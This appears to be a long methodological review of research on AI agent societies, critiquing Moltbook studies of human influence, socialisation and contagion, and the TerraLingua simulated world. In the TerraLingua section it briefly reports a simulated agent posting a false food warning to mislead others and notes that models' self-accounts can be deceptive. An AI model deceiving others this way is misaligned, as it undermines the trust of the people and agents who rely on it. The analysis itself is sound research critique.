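An account that posts at random times can also be classified as autonomous by chance. Five posts have only four gaps between them, and four random gaps are sometimes similar in length. The first five posts of such an account will give a coefficient below 0.5 between 13 and 20 percent of the time, depending on which of two common formulas for the standard deviation is used. Li classifies 15.3 percent of all accounts as autonomous, which is within that range. Many of the accounts had more than five posts, which makes this error less likely, but some of the "autonomous" ones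 may have been classified that way by chance.

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. They included comments and called anything above 0.7 irregular, so their results are not directly comparable with Li's. Ninety-nine of the 100 were irregular, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. The busiest account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person types. The accounts worked in bursts separated by long pauses, as one would expect from a program that starts, does several things and stops.

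Lewis uses the same kind of evidence for an agent called Dominus, one of the first on the site to write about whether it was conscious. On its first night, it posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after the previous one. A person could not have typed that comment into the site so quickly, but the owner could still have told the agent to discuss consciousness.

### Signals that do not agree

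Li looked for further support for the timing classes in promotional or otherwise suspicious wording in the posts, and in the kind of X account the owner had, since an account with no followers may exist only to run agents. Neither was significantly related to the timing classes (p = 0.20 for wording and p = 0.42 for ownership).

Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a different side of human involvement. That is possible, because an owner can schedule advertisements or type philosophy at odd hours. But unrelated measures don't confirm one another, and timing would also be unrelated to the other two signals if it had nothing to do with human involvement. Li accepts this reasoning in the discussion, writing that if the timing classes reflected only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles". Li then cites such relationships, apparently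 from an earlier analysis of ten days of data, although the fourteen-day results showed none.

This leaves the shutdown as the main test of the method, as Li acknowledges.

### The shutdown

After the database flaw became known, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. It reopened on 3 February, having cancelled every agent's login key. Li treats this as a natural experiment and reports that 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had coefficients above 1.0, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first.

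The 36.9 percent doesn't match Li's figure for all classifiable accounts, which is 54.8 percent. It does match the ten-day analysis, in which accounts needed only three posts and 2,877 of 7,807 were above 1.0. If the 87.7 percent comes from the fourteen-day analysis, it should be compared with 54.8 percent, and the difference shrinks from 51 points to 33. If the 87.7 percent comes from the ten-day analysis, comparing it with 36.9 percent is fair, but this tests a classification that Li has since replaced.

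A bigger problem is that the shutdown itself can make accounts look human. An agent that posts every four hours for fourteen days, apart from one 44-hour break, has 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its coefficient is about 1.02, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for the shutdown. Only accounts that posted before the shutdown and came back afterwards have this long gap, so some of those that came back quickly may have looked irregular because they came back.

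Li's figures for shorter periods seem to show the opposite, with the autonomous share rising from 9.2 percent at the peak before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the burst after it. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different periods. A period that starts after the reopening can't include the long gap, which may be why so many more accounts looked autonomous.

The dates of the outage are also uncertain. Li says it lasted from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours, not 44. Elsewhere Li writes that the site went down on 1 February, which would make the outage about 44 hours. Yet Li's data include 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is correct, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February.

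Even with perfect data, the experiment could not show who was writing, because every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, including agents whose owners had never told them what to post. The first agents to return were those whose owners were paying attention. Some of these owners may have been dictating posts, while others may have done nothing more than reconnect their agents.

Li also found that hostile posts about humans fell from 0.43 to 0.14 percent of all posts after the shutdown, while promotional posts rose from 20.1 to 28.0 percent. Li attributes the fall to operators having to rebuild their access and the rise to promoters reconnecting fastest. Both explanations are plausible, but if a fall and a rise both count as signs of human control, this comparison can't test for it.

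### Tracing six stories

To find out who started six of the viral stories, Li searched for each story's keywords and looked up the timing of the first account to use them.

| Story | First match (UTC) | First account's coefficient | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Between 1.0 and 2.0 | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Above 2.0 | Probably human |
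| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Above 2.0 | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | 0.88 | Probably human, because such posts fell by two thirds after the shutdown |
| "My human" | – | Too few posts | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | – | Too few posts | Mixed |

Li writes in the abstract that four of the six stories came from accounts with irregular timing, but only three of the accounts scored above 1.0. Li also emphasises that none came from a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence, because only four of the accounts that first posted the stories could be scored, and autonomous accounts are rare under Li's definition. If four accounts were picked at random from the 9,838, there would be about a 51 percent chance that none was autonomous and about a 39 percent chance that at least three scored above 1.0.

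The keywords are also very broad. The list for consciousness includes "existence", and the list for hostility includes "humans are", which would match a post saying that humans are asleep. The first post that matched the consciousness list discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but the agents run on trained models, which write such essays easily.

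Li also sees a human sense of humour in the founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." A person may well have written it, but a language model could have produced the same joke, especially on a site full of references to lobsters and moulting. The "my human" posts are easier to explain, because Moltbook's instructions to every agent included the phrase "your human". Before the shutdown, 17.2 percent of posts used such wording.

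Li also estimates that human influence in a conversation halves with roughly every reply. The estimate is based mainly on message length. Opening posts by human-influenced accounts averaged 108 words and the replies two levels down averaged 19, compared with 113 and 22 for autonomous accounts. Replies are shorter than opening posts on most forums, so the drop in length is weak evidence of whose ideas the messages contain.

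### Four busy accounts

The case for human control is stronger for a flood of comments in early February. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's first ten days of data, or 32.4 percent. Nearly all of their comments with a usable date were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person was running all four accounts with a script. Their share of comments fell to 0.5 percent after the site intervened.

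That inference is reasonable, although the 32 percent applies only to the comments Li collected. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 2.2 million comments on one day between 4 and 6 February, more than five times Li's total for the ten days. The four accounts' share of all comments could be much smaller, or Li may have missed many of their comments too.

Here Li treats mechanical timing as a sign of human manipulation, but for ordinary posts as a sign of autonomy. Either interpretation can be correct, because timing can show that a program sent a message but not whether a person chose its content.

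### Scheduled posts can still follow orders

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put its own agents on Moltbook and used a timer to wake them every 20 minutes. At each visit, the agents had to carry out seven steps in a fixed order, beginning with replies to comments on their own posts. An agent that posted at every visit would have a coefficient near 0, so Li's method would classify it as autonomous, even though people had written its whole routine. An owner who occasionally told an agent to post whatever it liked would produce uneven gaps between posts, even though the model chose every word.

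Researchers could check the method on agents like these, since they know the agents' instructions and when a person intervened. Li recommends such an experiment because he had no accounts whose true status was known. Owners could provide more direct evidence by sharing their harness's records, which could show whether a post followed a scheduled visit or a message from the owner.

Regular timing is no evidence of collective dynamics either. An agent that posts every four hours without ever reading the feed has a coefficient of variation of 0, even though no other agent has influenced it. The gaps between posts may be very uneven for an agent that posts only when another agent's message prompts it to. To find out whether agents influenced one another, researchers have to examine how the agents' posts depend on what those agents have read.

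## Moltbook: did interaction change the agents?

Two large studies of Moltbook reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether interaction changed the agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, conclude that agents kept writing about the same things regardless of what they read or how others received their posts. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude that agents respond to upvotes, share their communities' norms and spread conflict. Both studies treat the accounts as autonomous agents.

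### Scale without socialisation

Li, Li and Zhou analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February. They used a language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared posts by scoring the similarity of their embeddings (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). After the first few days, each day's average embedding was almost identical to the next day's, but individual posts still differed greatly.

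The stable average is weaker evidence than it looks. If any two posts have an average similarity of ρ, whether or not they come from the same day, then the averages of two days with *N* posts each have a similarity of about

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/N}$$

With ρ = 0.1, the similarity between two daily averages is 0.69 when each day has 20 posts and above 0.999 when each has 20,000. Moltbook's daily network of comments grew from 19 agents to 23,262 in its first week, so the daily averages would have become more alike even if no agent had changed.

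The same arithmetic affects the results for individual agents. Li, Li and Zhou took every agent with at least ten posts, split its posts into an earlier and a later half, and compared the averages of the two halves. Most agents drifted modestly, and the busiest drifted least. But if an agent never changes and its posts have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, it will still seem to drift by 0.17 when each half contains 5 posts and by 0.02 when each contains 50. The direction of drift is more telling, because noise would not hide a common direction across so many agents, and they moved away from the site's overall average as often as towards it.

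Two further tests had a proper comparison. For feedback, Li, Li and Zhou took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved closer to the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

$$\text{net progress}=\big[d(\text{next},\text{bottom})-d(\text{now},\text{bottom})\big]-\big[d(\text{next},\text{top})-d(\text{now},\text{top})\big]$$

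Here *d* is the distance between average embeddings. Shuffling the votes among the ten posts gave almost the same distribution of results. This null model suits the question because it keeps any drift in the agent's writing and removes only its connection with votes. The test could still miss a modest effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 percent of posts received no upvotes, and when most scores are zero, the choice of the "bottom three" is largely arbitrary.

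The other test compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it made afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it commented on than the earlier ones, and repeating the comparison with random posts from the same day gave much the same result. This is good evidence against a lasting change of subject, but not against a brief one. If commenting raised the similarity of only the agent's next post, from 0.1 to 0.5, the average over 20 posts would rise by just 0.02. Few agents can have had 20 posts both before and after a comment, since the average author made fewer than eight in total.

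Li, Li and Zhou also ranked agents each day by PageRank, which gives a high score to agents that receive comments from other high-scoring agents. The few agents at the top changed from day to day. When the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts, 15 received comments and only one received valid recommendations. So no lasting leaders had formed, but the site was less than two weeks old.

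### Responses to votes, norms and conflict

Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents up to 28 February. For each agent with an upvoted post, they found its most upvoted one and calculated what share of its posts came later. This share averaged about 60 percent for the agents with the most karma (a running total of approval from others) and about 35 percent for those with little. The average similarity between an agent's posts and its description of itself also fell from 0.345 to 0.256 after its most upvoted post.

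To look for norms, they sorted the posts in 189 communities into clusters and had a language model judge the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster. The model found a clear norm in 406 of 861 clusters, and 130 communities had at least one such cluster. But those ten posts will resemble one another however the cluster arose. A single script that posts repeatedly would produce a cluster, and so would an instruction that many agents share. Applying the same procedure to posts shuffled among communities would show how many "norms" it finds in groups that are not real communities.

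The complaints about mbc-20, a token that agents could create by posting a line of code, are better evidence. Such posts made up 57.2 percent of the dataset and 96 percent of all posts on 9 February. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one that read "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Training data cannot explain a complaint about that week's feed, so some agents probably wrote about what they had read. Still, the 305 complaints were only about 0.07 percent of the posts outside the flood. Feng and colleagues call the complaints norm enforcement, but they do not show that the complaints made any agent stop posting the code.

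Finally, hostile comments made up 13.7 percent of comments under hostile posts and 3.6 percent under other posts.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Li, Li and Zhou | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | 8 February | 28 February |
| Mass-repeated posts | Removed if repeated more than 1,000 times | Over half the dataset |
| Response to votes | Change in what agents write about | Amount of posting, and distance from self-description |
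| Comparison for votes | Votes shuffled among an agent's posts | None |
| Response to others | Later posts | Comments in the same thread |

The dates matter because the first study's data end one day before the flood of token posts. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.345 to its self-description and its token posts have a similarity of 0.1. If token posts make up just over a third of its later posts, its average falls to 0.256. That drop equals the entire change that Feng and colleagues attribute to social rewards. Their description of this comparison doesn't mention removing token posts.

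The studies also concern different kinds of influence. An agent may respond to a hostile post that is in its prompt but show no effect of it at its next visit, so both studies could be right about conflict. Their findings on votes disagree more directly, and only Li, Li and Zhou used a null model for votes.

### More posts after a popular one

Even if votes have no effect, some posts will come after the most popular one. If each of an agent's *n* posts is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share that comes later is

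$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This is 33 percent for three posts and 45 percent for ten, so the 35 percent among agents with little karma is about what we would expect by chance from agents with three or four posts.

The 60 percent at the other end needs another explanation, and there are at least two. Karma accumulates, so agents that keep posting after their best post tend to end up with more karma and appear at the top when agents are sorted by it. Early posts also had a larger audience. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 124,000 active agents a week during the launch, and less than a tenth as many later. An agent's most popular post would therefore tend to come early, before most of its other posts.

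Measuring posts per day instead would introduce regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual value to be followed by a more typical one. Suppose an agent averages four posts a day, but its popular posts usually come on days when it posts only once, because none of its other posts compete for attention. The next day it will probably make about four posts again. Success would seem to have quadrupled its output, when the agent had only returned to its average.

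Bursts of posting create a similar illusion. Suppose an agent makes five posts within an hour, once a day. If one of the five becomes popular at random, an average of two more will follow it within the hour, compared with 0.2 in an average hour of the day. An average of two also came before it, but an observer who counts only the later posts will miss them.

Shuffling the votes among an agent's own posts, without changing when they were posted, controls for bursts, because a post randomly labelled "popular" is also followed by two others. It does not control for quiet days or the shrinking audience, because it breaks the link between votes and timing. To control for these, a researcher could compare each popular post with an unpopular one that the same agent made on an equally quiet day of the same week. Matching by week also helps control for changes to Moltbook's instructions. Zerhoudi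 and colleagues identified six such changes in 40 days.

A better test would add upvotes to randomly chosen posts and see whether their authors post more. In a similar 2013 experiment with people, cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Muchnik and others found that one upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely.

### Hostile replies under hostile posts

Hostility could cluster in threads because some topics attract it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 are about scams and 900 are about other things. Of the scam posts, 40 are hostile, and of the others, 18 are. Whether or not the post itself is hostile, 20 percent of the comments are hostile under every scam post and 2 percent under every other post.

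Most hostile posts are then about scams. If all posts receive the same number of comments, 14.4 percent of comments under hostile posts are hostile, compared with 3.1 percent under other posts. These figures are close to those of Feng and colleagues, even though no commenter in the example responds to a post's tone.

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) used a null model in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, though for negative wording in general, not hostility specifically. Among nearly 1.5 million replies on Moltbook, 29.7 percent of replies to negative messages were negative. When they randomly reassigned replies to other messages, the figure fell to 19.7 percent. The overall amount of negativity therefore does not explain the ten-point excess.

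But this shuffle removes the effect of shared topic as well as the effect of influence. In the scam example, it would give every post 3.8 percent hostile comments, and the difference from 14.4 percent would look like contagion. Shuffling only among posts on the same topic would leave the figure at 14.4 percent and correctly show no effect. Matched threads would also control for topic, if each hostile post were paired with a civil one on the same topic, in the same community and at about the same time.

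Repeated comments by one agent can also be mistaken for spread between agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5 percent of threads with comments, a single agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of them. If that agent is hostile in its first comment and its fifth, the hostility has not spread to another agent. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, negative replies to negative messages fell from 29.7 to 23.5 percent, so busy accounts contributed to the pattern.

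Most replies to negative messages were neutral (53.4 percent). A day's posts predicted the mood of the next day's comments no better than the mood of the same day's comments (correlations of 0.54 and 0.55). This counts against a mood that builds up over days and is compatible with agents reacting to the messages immediately before them.

### Communities that sort their members

A community can also develop its own style without any member changing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 Moltbook communities for 18 weeks. Posts grew significantly more alike in 12 communities and significantly less alike in 8, while vocabularies grew more different between communities. Agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not become more similar to one another in any of the communities that converged overall.

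However, newcomers already resembled the communities they joined. Their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the community they chose and 0.34 to another community picked at random. Agents that matched their community also stayed about two days longer on average. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities attract and keep similar agents instead of changing them.

The evidence against gradual adaptation is fairly good, but the evidence for attraction is harder to interpret. An agent that posts in a community about cybersecurity will probably write about cybersecurity, so some of the match comes from the shared topic. The agent may also have read the community's feed just before its first post, in which case the match on arrival already includes the feed's influence. Comparing the first post with what the same agent writes without seeing the feed would separate that influence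 from the similarity the agent already had.

### Heavy tails and flat threads

Some of Moltbook's overall statistics look much like those of human social networks. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed eight months of data, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, and found that attention was heavy-tailed, with most posts receiving little and a few receiving a great deal. Above 100 comments, the share of posts with *k* comments fell roughly as *k* to the power −2.22, although a lognormal, which is also heavy-tailed, fitted better. New comments also became rarer as a post aged, much as they do on Twitter.

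A very simple process can produce a tail like this. Suppose each new item is a fresh post with probability *q*, and otherwise a comment that lands on an existing post with a probability proportional to the post's size (the post itself plus its comments). In the long run, the share of posts of size *k* falls as

$$k^{-\left(1+\frac{1}{1-q}\right)}$$

After De Marzo, Marin and Garcia removed spam, about 30 percent of all items were posts. With *q* = 0.3, the process gives an exponent of 2.4, not far from the observed 2.22. This process doesn't require agents to read posts or learn from them. A feed that shows busy posts more often would be enough to produce it.

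Heavy tails in activity can arise without any contact between agents. If some owners set their agents to post every minute and others once a week, the number of posts per agent in a week will range from 1 to about 10,000. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied a different population, agents that edited a public wiki, and reproduced heavy tails with models that have one adjustable number each and in which agents copy what they see. Copying is a form of influence and different timers are not, but both can produce heavy tails, so a heavy tail alone does not show that agents influenced one another.

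Clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be in contact with each other, is equally ambiguous. Five agents that wake at the same time and comment on every new post will comment on each other's posts and form a perfect cluster, even if none of them prefers the others.

The threads look less human. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 percent of threads no comment ever received a reply, that 91.4 percent of authors never commented under their own posts, and that the median first comment arrived after 55 seconds. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports an extremely heavy-tailed distribution of comments, with 0.16 percent of posts holding 52.8 percent of them. Those comments were mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots, with hardly any conversation.

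Agents also seldom returned each other's comments. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found reciprocal comments in 4.1 percent of 148,273 pairs. Estimates vary with the period and the definition. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives 19.7 percent for the first few days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues give 3.3 percent for 40 days. The 3.3 percent counts each direction as a separate link, and the same data give about 1.7 percent as a share of pairs. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 22 percent on Twitter, but the Twitter figure measures mutual follows, and following someone takes less effort than replying.

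Whether 3.3 percent is low also depends on the null model. If the same number of links connected agents at random, only about 0.008 percent would be mutual. A stricter model would preserve how many agents each one comments on and how many comment on it, because an account that comments on everybody will have some mutual links by chance. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found fewer mutual links on the site than in a set of null networks. Very busy accounts may explain much of this difference. In the data of Li, Li and Zhou, for instance, EnronEnjoyer wrote 166,624 comments and received 3,021.

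### What agents bring with them

If agents change little, their behaviour must come largely from how their owners set them up. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* tested this with thirteen agents, each of which used Moltbook for about 400 sessions over a week. One agent had the default settings. The others differed from it in their personality file (SOUL.md), their model, or their operating-rules file (AGENTS.md), which set how freely they could act and whether they kept memories.

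| What varied | Average words per message |
|---|---|
| Default agent | 92 |
| Personality: Oracle, Mirror, Contrarian, Explainer | 9, 84, 122, 261 |
| Model: GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 96, 144, 191, 216 |
| Rules: Drifter, Sentinel, Maverick, Ghost | 66, 85, 89, 93 |

The differences produced by the agents' files remained after a week of contact. Explainer wrote 28 times as much as Oracle that week, although both used the same model and site. Oracle's file included the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", while Explainer's called for complete answers with examples. Contrarian, whose file praised disagreement, used phrases of disagreement about three times as often per sentence as the default agent.

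Each setting had only one agent, so small differences could be due to chance. The default and personality agents also started each session with an instruction to follow their SOUL.md file, while the agents with other models were instructed only to "engage with the platform", so the model may not be the only reason these agents differed from the default.

The number of communities an agent posted in did not vary consistently with memory, which shows the danger of explaining single cases. Of the two agents with cautious rules, Ghost, which had no memory, posted in eleven communities, while Sentinel, which had memory, posted in four. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits and therefore explores more. But of the two agents with freer rules, Drifter, which had no memory, posted in five communities, while Maverick, which had memory, posted in eight.

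## TerraLingua: does a language-model ecology keep producing new culture?

TerraLingua is a simulated world that Cognizant AI Lab presented in March 2026. The researchers wrote every prompt and recorded every action, so they can rerun it with different settings, which nobody can do with Moltbook. Its agents age, die and have offspring, but they can leave texts that later agents read and change. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes power struggles, specialised roles and knowledge that outlived the agents that recorded it.

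The world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose edges wrap round. Twenty agents each start with 50 units of energy and at most 100 time steps to live. Each step uses one unit, food restores energy, and an agent dies when its energy or its time runs out. An agent sees only nearby squares. At each step it can move, give or steal energy, handle written objects, or use 50 units to produce a child, which inherits its personality with random changes. Besides this one action, it may send a message to the agents in view.

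A written object is a named text of up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Its author decides how long it lasts, which can be forever. Other agents can read, edit or destroy it when they stand on its square or carry it.

### What the prompts tell the agents

Each agent's prompt includes its name and describes it as "an autonomous living being". The prompt states that the agent will die if it runs out of energy or time, and at every step it shows how much of each remains. It also lists seven personality traits "determining the way you act", including honesty, openness and dominance, each with a number from −1 to 1. An eighth number sets the agent's desire to reproduce. The researchers chose traits to partly offset language models' tendency to cooperate.

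The standard prompt tells agents that they have "no set goal" and may explore, cooperate, compete, fight or do anything else they like, so none of them has to write. It also tells them that written objects have effects to discover, although these objects only hold text. One agent wrote an "Energy Sharing Hub" and told readers to activate it to transfer 10 units, which no object could do. The hint about undiscovered effects may have encouraged this.

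Cognizant emphasises that agents left farewell notes, such as "I WAS HERE", without being instructed to. But the prompt described them as living beings and included the number of steps they had left, and the training data contain many examples of last words. Giving one isolated agent the same prompt near the end of its life would show how often it writes a farewell without having read anyone else's.

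### Eight versions of the world

The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times. Every agent used the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and a run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps. In the table, a lineage is a chain of objects in which each builds on an earlier one. Dashes mark figures the researchers don't give.

| Condition | Difference from Core | Average length in steps | Objects per agent | Longest lineage, average |
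|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce food, standard prompt | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Long Memory | Agents see the last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| No Personality | No traits | – | – | – |
| No Motivation | Prompt gives only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Creative | Prompt urges agents to innovate and take risks | 108 | 9.62 | – |
| Writing Cost | Each new object costs 10 units of energy | – | – | – |
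| Inert | Agents can write objects but not read any | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food and a 20-step memory | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

Removing the closing remarks about free choice and undiscovered effects cut objects per agent by more than half, so those remarks accounted for much of the writing. Creative agents wrote the most but neglected food and offspring, and their populations lasted barely longer than one agent's lifetime.

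TerraLingua concludes that agents in Abundance rarely built on earlier work, because their lineages were shorter than those in Core. But the Abundance runs were only a quarter as long. Dividing the average lineage length by the average run length gives about 24 links per 100 steps in Abundance and 26 in Long Memory, compared with 10 in Core and 2 in Inert. This rough calculation suggests that agents with longer memories built on earlier objects faster but died out sooner. It also widens the gap between Core and Inert.

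### The AI Anthropologist

One run can produce thousands of objects, so the researchers analysed the records with a system of language models they call the AI Anthropologist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each agent's log and attached labels such as "altruism" or "deception", then did the same for groups of agents with labels such as "hierarchy" and "economy". It also scored each object's novelty from 0 to 5. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified each object's ancestors and sorted objects into four types, from simple information to rules and governance.

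This approach could ease the emergence problem with the counting methods used for Echo, since a model reading the logs may identify a new kind of institution that nobody had thought to count. The researchers used that freedom only in part, because they developed the labels while looking at early runs and then kept them unchanged, with one label for anything unexpected.

The AI Anthropologist may read familiar social stories into text written by a similar model. If an agent writes "peace alliance", it is easy to label the result a coalition even if no agent behaves differently. Some of the instructions also favour the richer interpretation. For example, when an object fits two types, Haiku must choose the more complex one.

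The researchers required Sonnet to support each label with an exact quotation. In a second pass, Sonnet compared the labels with the log and corrected or removed bad ones. These checks should catch invented evidence, but Sonnet may well repeat its own misinterpretations in the second pass. The researchers also mention a comparison with human assessments, but don't report how often the two agreed. Another useful check would be to shuffle messages and texts among agents from different runs. If the AI Anthropologist still found norms and hierarchies in the shuffled logs, those labels would be weak evidence about how agents interact.

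### Norms, roles and commands

The evidence for cooperative norms comes mainly from these labels, which were most frequent in Inert, where agents couldn't read one another's objects. TerraLingua suggests that norms there were short-lived because no text preserved them. That is possible, but then both frequent and rare norms could count as evidence that written objects matter. The counts are also divided by group size, so one norm counts as 0.5 in a group of two and 0.05 in a group of twenty. Inert had the most groups, so small groups may have raised its score.

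Labels for division of labour fit the researchers' account better, since they were rarest in Inert. In the clearest example, a guide recommended exploration for agents with high openness and safety work for those with high neuroticism. The agents chose to organise themselves this way, but the personality categories came from their prompts.

About 41 percent of the agents in a community read a typical object from that community, compared with 6 percent of outsiders. TerraLingua takes this as a sign of shared group memory. But agents have to reach an object to read it, and the program that identifies communities relies partly on who met whom. Neighbours would therefore tend to read the same objects even if the texts had no effect on them.

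Attempts at governance appear in the texts. At step 2,603 of one run, an object named "command beacon" contained an order for all beings to report to (0,6). Over the next hundred steps, other objects contained calls for independence, and one included the statement "Mandates are outdated". These look like replies to the order, so the texts probably influenced one another.

It is less clear that the agents governed anything. Agents see positions relative to themselves, so (0,6) means six squares north of whoever is reading. A reader standing where the beacon was written could work out the right square, but after one step the same coordinates would refer to a different square. The agents' movements would be better evidence than the manifestos, because they would show whether readers gathered in one place.

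### How a warning grew

Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) traces the starvation of agents to a lineage of written objects. The first, from step 0, contained the warning "Unknown dangers may be present." By step 9 a descendant read "DO NOT APPROACH FOOD", and at step 20 another included an instruction to spread the warning. By step 35 the text had become "ALL FOOD AREAS ARE FATAL". Food was plentiful and harmless, but agents gathered less of it, gave one another energy to create more warnings, and eventually starved.

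The agent that wrote the first warning had not yet read anything by another agent, so the warning arose without interaction. The later versions are harder to explain without interaction, though a single agent repeatedly rewriting its own warning might also have made it more alarming. Rerunning the world from the same starting point without the first object would show whether a panic was likely anyway.

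Other lineages were more constructive. In Core, greetings led to lists of shared projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy and finally to a master plan. To find such links, Haiku read what the authoring agent had seen, remembered and reasoned, along with a list of possible ancestors. A shared idea was enough for a link, and the researchers kept links to which Haiku assigned a confidence of at least 0.7.

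The Inert runs show why this method needs a baseline. Their longest lineages averaged 51 links even though no agent could read any object. Messages and the agents' own memories could have carried some of the ideas, but Haiku may also have linked texts that were similar only because the same model wrote them. The excess in Core is large, but its 175 links are not 175 cases of one agent learning from another's text.

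Some texts provide more direct evidence. A "Collaboration Wiki" from step 30 of one run named five contributors and the objects they had written or improved. The logs could show whether its author had read those objects.

### What the comparisons remove

The Inert condition comes closest to separating interaction from the model prior, but its agents could still exchange messages. They also lost access to their own notes, and their prompts were shorter, which the researchers think may have helped them survive. A fairer control would let each agent read its own objects but not those of other agents, like the solitary agents in the budget experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

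TerraLingua tested only one model. Emergence AI, a startup, tested more than one in a different simulated world. Fortune (2026) reports that a world run by Claude stayed democratic and had no crime, while one run by Grok recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each model was simulated only once, so chance could explain part of the difference, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat TerraLingua's results as typical of language models in general.

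Selection can act on agents, through which ones survive and reproduce, and on texts, through which ones agents reuse. The No Personality condition removes the agents' inherited traits, but the texts they wrote were on average as complex as those in Core. This suggests that the evolution of personalities was not responsible for the texts' complexity. The Inert condition stops agents from favouring some texts over others, but it also stops them from copying any. No condition keeps the copying but makes the choice of texts random, as a neutral shadow would.

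Survival alone is weak evidence that a text is useful, because an object can stay on the grid forever even if no agent reads it. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, avoid this problem by giving three agents a shared text store whose contents decay. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* also stresses reuse, contrasting TerraLingua with AI Village, where agents write exhaustive records but don't go back to them.

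### A readable substrate for artificial life

Najarro and colleagues see TerraLingua as part of a new kind of artificial life. Researchers have traditionally built artificial life in software, robots or biochemistry, and usually had to choose between simple parts they could understand and complex ones they could not. Collectives of language-model agents are supposed to be both complex and understandable, because each agent is complicated inside, like a cell in an organism, but communicates in words a researcher can follow.

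In TerraLingua, for example, one agent posted a warning that food was sparse to the south. According to its recorded reasoning, it wanted to mislead others and have a clear path. Channon had no such record in Geb, and could only watch what agents did and count their genes. But Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that models' accounts of themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking them against other evidence, such as behaviour and activity inside the model.

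They also require that a result hold when incidental details of the design change. TerraLingua meets this requirement only in part, since the researchers varied the prompts and the food supply but not the model. The AI Anthropologist works from outside the society, using the logs, although Najarro and colleagues describe it as embedded. Its position outside is an advantage, because the agents cannot write to please it.

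### Whether the novelty continues

Most objects received a novelty score of 0. In Core, 0.21 percent scored above 4.2, compared with 1.06 percent in Abundance. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Sonnet compared each object only with objects from earlier steps, so if all twenty agents wrote a greeting at step 0, every greeting could count as completely new. One that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5. Ten such greetings would make up 1 percent of a run with 1,000 objects but only 0.2 percent of a run with 5,000. The scoring can't explain the whole gap, because the share was also low in Creative, which had very short runs.

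The percentages also combine objects from entire runs, so they don't show whether highly novel objects were still appearing near the end. They don't measure novelty relative to the training data either, so a freedom manifesto can be new to the grid even if the training data contains many similar texts.

The researchers therefore also look for long lineages and increasing complexity. Their complexity score combines a text's use of rare words, its compressed length, how poorly an older language model predicts it, and how deeply its sentences are nested. A long list of random, unusual words would score high on the first three measures. Creative had the highest average score, 0.73 against 0.68 in Core, although its populations lasted only about one lifetime. Complex text is therefore not a reliable sign that culture has built up over generations.

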